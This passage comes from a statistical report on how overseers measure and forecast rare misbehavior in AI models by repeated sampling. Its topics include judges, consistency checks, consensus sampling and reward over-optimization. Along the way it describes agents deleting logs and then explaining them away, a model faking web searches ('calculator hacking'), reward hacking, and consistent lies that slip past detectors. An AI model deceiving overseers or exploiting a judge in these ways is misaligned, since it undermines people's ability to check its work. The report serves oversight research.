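The formula also shows when extra draws stop helping. Suppose a system retries each task until the judge accepts an output, up to n times. It fails only if all n draws are bad, so its failure rate is E[θⁿ]. A second attempt cuts that rate a hundredfold under even risk, but no number of attempts changes it under fixed failures. Retries also help little on an input with a θ of 99%, where ten draws are all bad 90% of the time.

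A majority vote has a lower ceiling. As the number of programs grows, the vote comes to fail on every input that most programs get wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate could not fall below 5 in a million. In another, seven programs did better than any other number, because a small group is more likely than a larger one to get a hard input right by luck.

Developers use the same mathematics to measure reliability. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applied pass^k to 507 business tasks, each run 20 times.

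Squaring the observed share of bad draws overestimates θ² on average, because it counts each draw as paired with itself. If 3 of 10 draws are bad, squaring gives 0.3², or 9%. The estimator in *τ-bench*, applied here to bad draws, counts only pairs of different draws. Both draws are bad in 3 of the 45 possible pairs, which gives 6.7%.

### When a thousand draws are worth ten

Suppose an overseer draws 100 outputs on each of ten randomly chosen tasks, and all 1,000 are acceptable. The true misbehavior rate could still be 1%, even though the rule of three appears to put it below 0.3%. Under fixed failures, where the model always misbehaves on the same 1% of tasks, ten random tasks will include none of the bad ones 90% of the time. Taking more draws per task would hardly change the chance of a clean result.

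Statisticians call such data clustered. Draws on the same input tend to resemble each other, so another draw on that input adds less information than a draw on a new one. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, corrects for this with the design effect, a formula from survey research. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of draws per input and ρ is the correlation between draws on the same input. Dividing the total number of draws by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent draws.

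| Pattern | ρ | Design effect for 100 draws per task | What 1,000 draws are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even risk | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Risky tenth | 0.09 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed failures | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The overseer doesn't know ρ in advance, and ten inputs are too few to estimate it well. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections. For estimating the average rate, one draw on each of 1,000 tasks is a safer use of the samples.

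Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why more draws per question bring diminishing returns. With N questions and K draws on each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance between draws / K) / N

Raising K shrinks only the second term. In an example where the questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, two draws per question cut the variance by a third compared with one draw, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the draws on each question, then calculating the error from the spread of those averages, because treating all KN answers as separate observations wrongly assumes they are independent.

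Questions can form clusters too. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Safety tests often include many rewordings of one request, so their naive standard errors can also be too small.

Repeated draws are still useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from drawing different answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore made small differences between models much easier to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published results for agents too often rest on a single run.

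How to divide the draws should depend on the purpose of the test. An overseer investigating one deleted log wants to know θ for the input that led to the deletion, so every draw should use that input. Estimating how often agents will delete logs across a company requires many different tasks, with repeated draws on the flagged ones to learn how the risk is distributed.

An estimate of θ also applies only to the exact wording sampled, so it is a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, and θ often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, θ was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

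### Forecasting behaviors too rare to sample

A developer may test a model on a thousand inputs and then release it to people who will send it billions. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the worst of those billions from the test inputs. They use the value of θ for each test input, which is informative even if the test produced no bad outputs.

They extrapolate from how the highest rates grow as the set of inputs gets larger. Suppose one input in 100 has a θ of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a θ of at least 10⁻⁴. For a tenfold increase in inputs, the exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. They assume that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by the same proportion, so one input in 10,000 should have a θ of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a θ of at least about 1.7%. In practice, they transform the ten highest values of θ to −log(−log θ), which makes this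 kind of growth linear, and then fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

The forecast was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. It predicted the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from a sample of 100 to 1,000 of them. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which saved computing because it could be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores did so 72% of the time.

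The forecasts still missed by a factor of about 50 on average, because some were very far off. A smaller experiment estimated θ from 100 or more sampled answers per request, which is closer to what an overseer cares about. Its forecasts missed by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and they were right in three cases out of four about whether the highest θ would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad output when each of n inputs gets one draw:

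1 − (1 − θ(x₁)) × (1 − θ(x₂)) × … × (1 − θ(xₙ))

The probability of at least one bad output can be close to 1 even if no single input looks dangerous. If 100,000 inputs each have a θ of one in 10,000, the developer should expect about ten bad outputs and will almost certainly see at least one.

The method assumes that the inputs after release resemble those in the test, and the team checked it only on up to 1,000 times as many inputs as it had measured. Its result also depends on ten values, so another test set of the same size can give a different answer. The method does not work at all for fixed failures. A test of 50 tasks has a 60% chance of including none of the bad tasks, and then every θ is zero and there is no line to extend.

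Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a milder form of this problem using prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and a public dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They show that the forecast is too low whenever the test set lacks a rare, riskier kind of input that turns up after release. A better formula cannot fix this if the common inputs carry no information about the rare ones.

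They propose training the model so that its risks follow the line. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made leaks rarer. A model trained this way may learn to score well on the measure without becoming safer, so they checked by sampling longer replies and found no leaks from the trained models.

Angell and colleagues got good forecasts by using importance sampling to estimate θ for harmful answers in general instead of for one sentence. But their 7,725 inputs were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests. They split these inputs at random into a test set and a set that stood in for later use. Almost every request would have had rewordings in both sets, so the forecasts were hardly tested on new requests.

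A related problem is forecasting what happens when people try the same inputs many more times. With 100 draws per task, 63% of tasks would go wrong at least once under even risk, 10% under the risky tenth, and 1% under fixed failures. The forecast therefore depends on how θ varies across inputs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied math problems and harmful requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that after many attempts, the average depended mostly on a small number of inputs with a very low chance of success on any one attempt.

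They fitted a curve to the spread of those chances and used it to predict the results of further sampling. On artificial data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples than extending the trend in the average. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea with a beta-binomial model, which assumes that θ follows one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The choice of curve matters most where the data are weakest. For example, 100 draws with no bad output can hardly distinguish an input whose θ is one in 1,000 from one whose θ is zero.

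Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) avoided extrapolation by using a very large sample in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often a judge found each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better on the misbehaviors whose rates changed most.

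The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. More samples wouldn't have helped, because the error came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product.

The team also looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 replies from the released model and found none. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of any one kind at about 0.0004%. They claimed a higher bound of 0.0029%, because they assumed that their search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If it depends on a tool that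 the earlier model didn't have, the old conversations may never trigger it.

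## When agreement between samples is a sign of truth

Counting bad outputs requires a judge who can recognize them. When someone asks a model a factual question, there may be no such judge, since people mostly ask questions they can't answer. Several methods instead compare the model's answers with one another. If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer on nearly every draw. If it hasn't, it will often give a plausible answer anyway, and that answer may change from draw to draw. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

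Self-consistency voting, which dates from 2022, samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most common final answer. This makes answers more accurate, and developers soon began to treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, for example to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that the method was never designed to measure confidence.

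SelfCheckGPT (2023) applied the same reasoning to hallucinations. It samples several responses to one prompt and scores how well they agree, for example by counting shared words or by having another model look for contradictions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that such methods assume facts stay stable across samples while invented content varies.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

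Counting shared words understates agreement when the same answer is worded differently, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy instead measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The standard account is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

The method has three steps. The first is to sample about ten answers to the question. The second is to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that check, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group. The third step is to compute the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

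SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose ten samples give the following answers, one of which names a protein other than KRAS.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
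| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.33 if nine agreed and one differed, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. A more exact version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave its answers, but simple counting works about as well.

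The team tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions covering trivia, biology, general knowledge, web searches and math word problems. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations both scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

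To test longer texts, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Resampling a sentence doesn't work well here, because one sample may describe the person's family and the next their profession. The team instead split the biographies into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true.

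The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed could change them. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. In all these cases, the samples may agree. If the model had given the wrong answer, G12D, ten times, the entropy would be zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. In this report's terms, semantic entropy detects stochastic errors and can miss both systematic errors and strategic misbehavior.

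### Wrong answers that don't change

The more of a model's errors repeat across samples, the more this limit matters. Farquhar and colleagues thought that arbitrary errors, which vary between samples, were a main category, because a method suited only to those errors had beaten methods that could also catch other kinds. That was a reasonable inference for the models and questions they used, but the method has done worse in later tests on other questions.

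TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on this set. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be much use. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar AUROC for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, 0.60, and 0.58 for its approximation of SelfCheckGPT, though that paper promotes a competing detector.

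In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common repeated errors are. They drew three answers per question from each of four small models. When all three answers were wrong, at least two of them matched in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. For example, all three answers to a question about which sport Masahito Noto plays were baseball, but he plays football.

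Disagreement between draws had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on the scattered errors, but only 0.34 to 0.55 on the repeated ones, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap is circular, because they had sorted the errors by agreement. When they used other measures of how much the full responses varied, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but appeared in every test. Sorting errors with three draws is also crude, because a model that gives a particular wrong answer only half the time still has a 50% chance of giving it at least twice in three draws.

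Ding's study has far more draws per question. Fifty-three members of a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question they ran. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of draws for 77% of the results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of results and was wrong in 36% of them. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but doesn't test this.

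I'd expect the true error rates to be somewhat lower.

Ding acknowledges that some of the questions look ambiguous or mislabeled. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer that the model gives consistently looks like a confident error. In a smaller check with ten draws per question, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options rather than on science. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content across the different orders for only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Resampling the original question 50 times couldn't have revealed this, because the options were in the same order every time. Revealing it required changing the input in a way that shouldn't have affected the answer, much as Ammann and Knight did when they shifted radar points.

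A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer even when the model is able to give the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, selected questions that a small model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the text around each question. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from polar bear to Arctic fox. Changes of this kind caused errors on 3% to 14% of the questions, and the models gave 9% to 43% of those wrong answers with high certainty. The prompts were ordinary, and some explicitly asked for accuracy, yet these errors look like lying from the outside because the model firmly states something false when it could have stated the truth.

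### Asking other models

If a model repeats the same mistakes across its samples, samples from a different model might reveal them. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a version that takes little compute, which measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model.

Some evidence suggests that different models often make different mistakes, so their agreement can be a sign of truth. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer, the questions they got wrong after a change of prompt overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that two of their models both got wrong, but both models repeated a wrong answer on only 67 of them.

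On standard multiple-choice tests, however, models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

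Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and even unrelated models might choose it. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

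Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. With four options per question, they would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. The measure, called CAPA, is

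(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 88% of questions, CAPA is 0.067/0.187, or about 0.36. A score of zero would mean the models agree no more often than chance. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. They also found that models used as judges favor models that make similar mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

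A panel of different models therefore adds less information than its size suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. Their own study asks how often two models both accept a false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share

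p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share to 4.2%. An overseer choosing a second model may therefore gain more from picking a more accurate one than from picking one made by a different developer.

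The measurements mostly support this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

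They also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. The program asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Judging by the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses any error that two models make consistently, by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would pass the check almost every time, however often it was wrong.

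*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which is more optimistic about agreement between models, examined six problems where all four models on its panel agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In another, the models all counted an engine's revolutions under the same faulty assumption and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. The paper also counts one case as a genuine error because the models gave the right energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram, though this could as easily be called a misunderstanding about units.

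### Sampling only what several models would produce

Voting and semantic entropy compare finished answers, whereas Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare probabilities. They are concerned with harm that nobody can see by inspecting an output, such as a hidden message in an image or a subtle security flaw in a long program. They argue that an output is safer if several models could each have produced it.

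The algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. In each round it picks a model at random, draws one output, and looks up the probability that every model gives to that output. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

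If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains and returns no answer.

The algorithm might be run on three models, two of them assumed safe. If they give an ordinary answer probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the two smallest average 2.5% and all three average 3%, so the algorithm accepts the answer 83% of the time (2.5/3). If a faulty model produces a harmful output with probability one in 1,000, and the other two would each produce it with probability one in a billion, the algorithm accepts that output only about 3 times in a million.

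Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If the two safest of three models each have a risk of one in a million on some prompt and R is 10, the chance of an unsafe output is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The proof holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody has written down.

The guarantee is relative to the safest models, so if two of the three have learned the same harmful habit, the algorithm will pass it on. This makes the evidence on shared errors a serious concern. The user also needs access to each model's output probabilities. The bound covers only a single prompt, so risk can build up over repeated use.

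The proof limits harm but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will give an answer. How often it abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is 1 if they give every output the same probability and 0 if they never produce the same output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most 12% after 20, but doubling the rounds also doubles the limit on risk. For long texts the overlap may be tiny, because two models rarely give similar probabilities to the same thousand words. The method is better suited to short choices, such as whether an agent should delete a log or keep it.

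In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no tampered images across 30 prompts, and with four rounds it never abstained. But 30 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so their outputs overlapped far more than those of separately trained models would have.

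### What interviewers have learned about consistency

Police officers and courts have long had to judge how credible a repeated story is. Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag note in *The inconsistent suspect* that many people take inconsistency as a sign of lying and consistency as a sign of honesty. Experiments give this belief little support.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Across repeated statements by the same person, liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). The data were almost ten times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Liars contradicted themselves slightly more often within a single statement, but that result was fragile.

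The usual explanation is that liars and truth-tellers prepare differently. Liars know that people distrust a changing story, so they settle on one version and repeat it. Truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, leaving out some details and adding others. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* suggests that good liars may therefore be more consistent than honest witnesses.

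Changing the questions can make a rehearsed story harder to repeat. In an experiment in the thesis *inconsistencies as cues to deception*, 150 participants gave free accounts of two events and then had a second interview. Liars repeated less of their first account than truth-tellers did, especially when the interviewer switched back and forth between the events.

Unlike a suspect, a language model can't rehearse its story between samples, because each fresh sample is generated without memory of the earlier ones. But a model that learned a particular false account in training could still repeat it in every sample. A false account made up on the spot might vary more. Asked why a log is missing, the model might write in one sample that the file was corrupted and in another that it had expired. Semantic entropy could flag those answers, but it would flag honest confusion too.

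Separate samples are perhaps more like several suspects interviewed separately, and the meta-analysis was inconclusive about such interviews. Suspects usually have to agree on a lie beforehand to tell the same one, but samples from one model can match because the same weights produced them. Comparing statements with the evidence showed by far the clearest difference between liars and truth-tellers, at 1.38 standard deviations, particularly when interviewers initially withheld the evidence. An overseer can make the same comparison with only one answer, by checking the agent's explanation against the transcript and files.

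## Choosing the best of several samples

A developer who has a judge can use it to check each output. The system can then return a good one and discard the rest, so the developer doesn't need to rely on agreement between samples.

Developers commonly choose among samples in one of two ways. In best-of-n, the system draws n outputs and the user receives the one the judge scores highest. In rejection sampling, the system draws one output at a time until the judge accepts one. The judge is often a set of software tests or a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

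If the judge never makes mistakes, either method fails on a given input only when all n draws are bad, which has probability θⁿ. Suppose an agent deletes a log in 20% of draws. Three draws will all delete it 0.8% of the time, and ten draws will all delete it about once in 10 million. In practice judges make mistakes, and as n grows, these soon matter more than the number of draws.

### What a fallible judge lets through

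Suppose the judge accepts 10% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones. Of 1,000 draws from this agent, about 200 are bad and 800 are good. The judge accepts 20 of the bad ones and 720 of the good ones, so 20 of the 740 accepted outputs are bad, or 2.7%. If the judge accepts a bad output with probability b and a good one with probability g, the bad share of accepted outputs is

θb / (θb + (1 − θ)g)

With the same judge, other misbehavior rates give these results.

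| Misbehavior rate θ | Bad share of accepted outputs | Average draws until the judge accepts one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 |

*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is good by g/b, which is 9 here, so odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1. If the model always misbehaves, the odds of a good output are zero, and they stay zero when multiplied by 9.

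The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out for math solutions that a judge has filtered. Each draw on an input is independent, so an output that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Extra draws make it less likely that the user gets nothing. With one draw and a θ of 20%, the user gets a good output 72% of the time, a bad one 2% of the time and nothing 26% of the time. With up to three draws, those figures become 95.6%, 2.7% and 1.8%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general formula, in which the chance of a good output levels off at the share of accepted outputs that are good, here 97.3%. Retrying also raises the chance that a bad output reaches the user, because some runs that would have ended with nothing now end with a bad output that the judge accepted.

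A long run of rejections suggests that θ is high. This judge will reject five draws in a row on about one input in 800 if θ is 20%, but on 59% of inputs if θ is 100%. When θ is 100%, a system that keeps drawing until something passes will eventually return a bad output, and unless it records the rejections, nobody will know that the judge rejected all the earlier draws.

### Asking the judge more than once

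The other way to lower the bad share is to make b smaller relative to g. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had several copies of a model vote on each output and sampled a new output if too few approved. In their first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem, and then a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 runs. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong answers (b) and 73% of the right ones (g). By the formula, 32% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

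With six checkers voting, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. In a second test, a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Voting reduced the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. In the paper, an answer needs four approvals out of six to pass, but the paper's formula gives the published predictions only if the threshold is three. At that threshold, the vote would pass about 11% of wrong math answers and 95% of right ones.

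Watts and Sokol prove that with enough checkers and a suitable threshold, the failure rate can fall as low as the user likes, provided that some good output has a higher approval rate than any bad one. They estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the first test and 160 times as much in the second. Those estimates come from only 50 or 100 sampled outputs per test. Samples that small would probably miss a bad output that appears once in 10,000 draws, and if every checker approved that output, it would invalidate the estimates. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition on approval rates when the number of possible outputs is large.

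Outputs that fool most judges are common in some domains. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A third of these answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. Since b grew by a larger factor than g, the overall odds got slightly worse. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, a majority of nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right ones by 7%. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges would give, so whether it helps depends on how many bad outputs most of them would accept.

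### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests are a common way to judge code, but they miss many errors. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how many wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They had each model write dozens or hundreds of programs per task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

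Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For many of these models, even the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. No number of attempts could close that gap, contrary to some developers' hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying enough times.

They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program that passes the tests does more harm than a correct one does good. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing time was free. When the ratio of harm to benefit was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

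More attempts can do harm because θ varies between inputs, even though the bad share for any single input stays fixed. Suppose half the tasks have a θ of 20%, half have a θ of 90%, and the judge is the one in the table. Then 12% of the outputs it accepts on the first attempt are bad, compared with 48% of those it accepts on the fifth, because by then nearly all the tasks with a θ of 20% already have an accepted output. An overseer should therefore be more suspicious of an output that passed only after many rejections. The bad share rose steeply with the number of attempts for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and slowly for others. The researchers could not explain the difference.

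Iyengar later ran a similar analysis with 17 models and found that b also depends on the model. The HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two papers measure different things, and their trends run in opposite directions. A strong model's accepted programs are wrong less often because it makes fewer mistakes, even though each mistake is more likely to pass. If Vicuna were wrong 90% of the time and GPT-4o 10% of the time, and the tests accepted every correct program, then 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

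A developer who measures a judge's error rate on one model therefore can't assume the same rate for the next. If the judge is a reward model, adjusting its threshold may be enough to correct for the change. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. This correction isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail a program, because they have no threshold.

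### When a higher score means a worse output

As n grows, the winning output in best-of-n comes from the very top of the judge's range, so performance depends on how often the judge is right about the outputs it scores highest rather than on its average accuracy. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that drawing until the judge accepts an output beats best-of-n for the same compute, and that both methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows without limit. They also prove that results from small samples generally can't predict that accuracy.

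An output can get a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it, and picking the highest score selects for both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. If true quality and the judge's error are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread, only half of the top output's lead over the average score is expected to come from higher quality.

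Random error of that kind makes selection less effective but not harmful, because a larger lead in score still means a better output on average, even if only half of the lead is real. Selection does harm when the judge is consistently wrong about unusual outputs. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep giving higher scores to answers that are far too long. Stronger selection then picks those answers more often. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when they want to stress that the output exploits a flaw in the scoring.

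Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it, using up to 90,000 of its preferences. They then selected outputs with a small model and scored the winners with the large one. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell. It fitted the formula

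true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks when d is α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 when n is about 147 and fall to 0.66 at n = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with n up to 60,000. Over-optimization was less severe with larger judges and with judges trained on more data.

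The researchers warned that the formula might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which their own models were too weak to do. In their experiments, the model did not try to fool the judge. The selection step found the judge's mistakes by searching through ordinary outputs.

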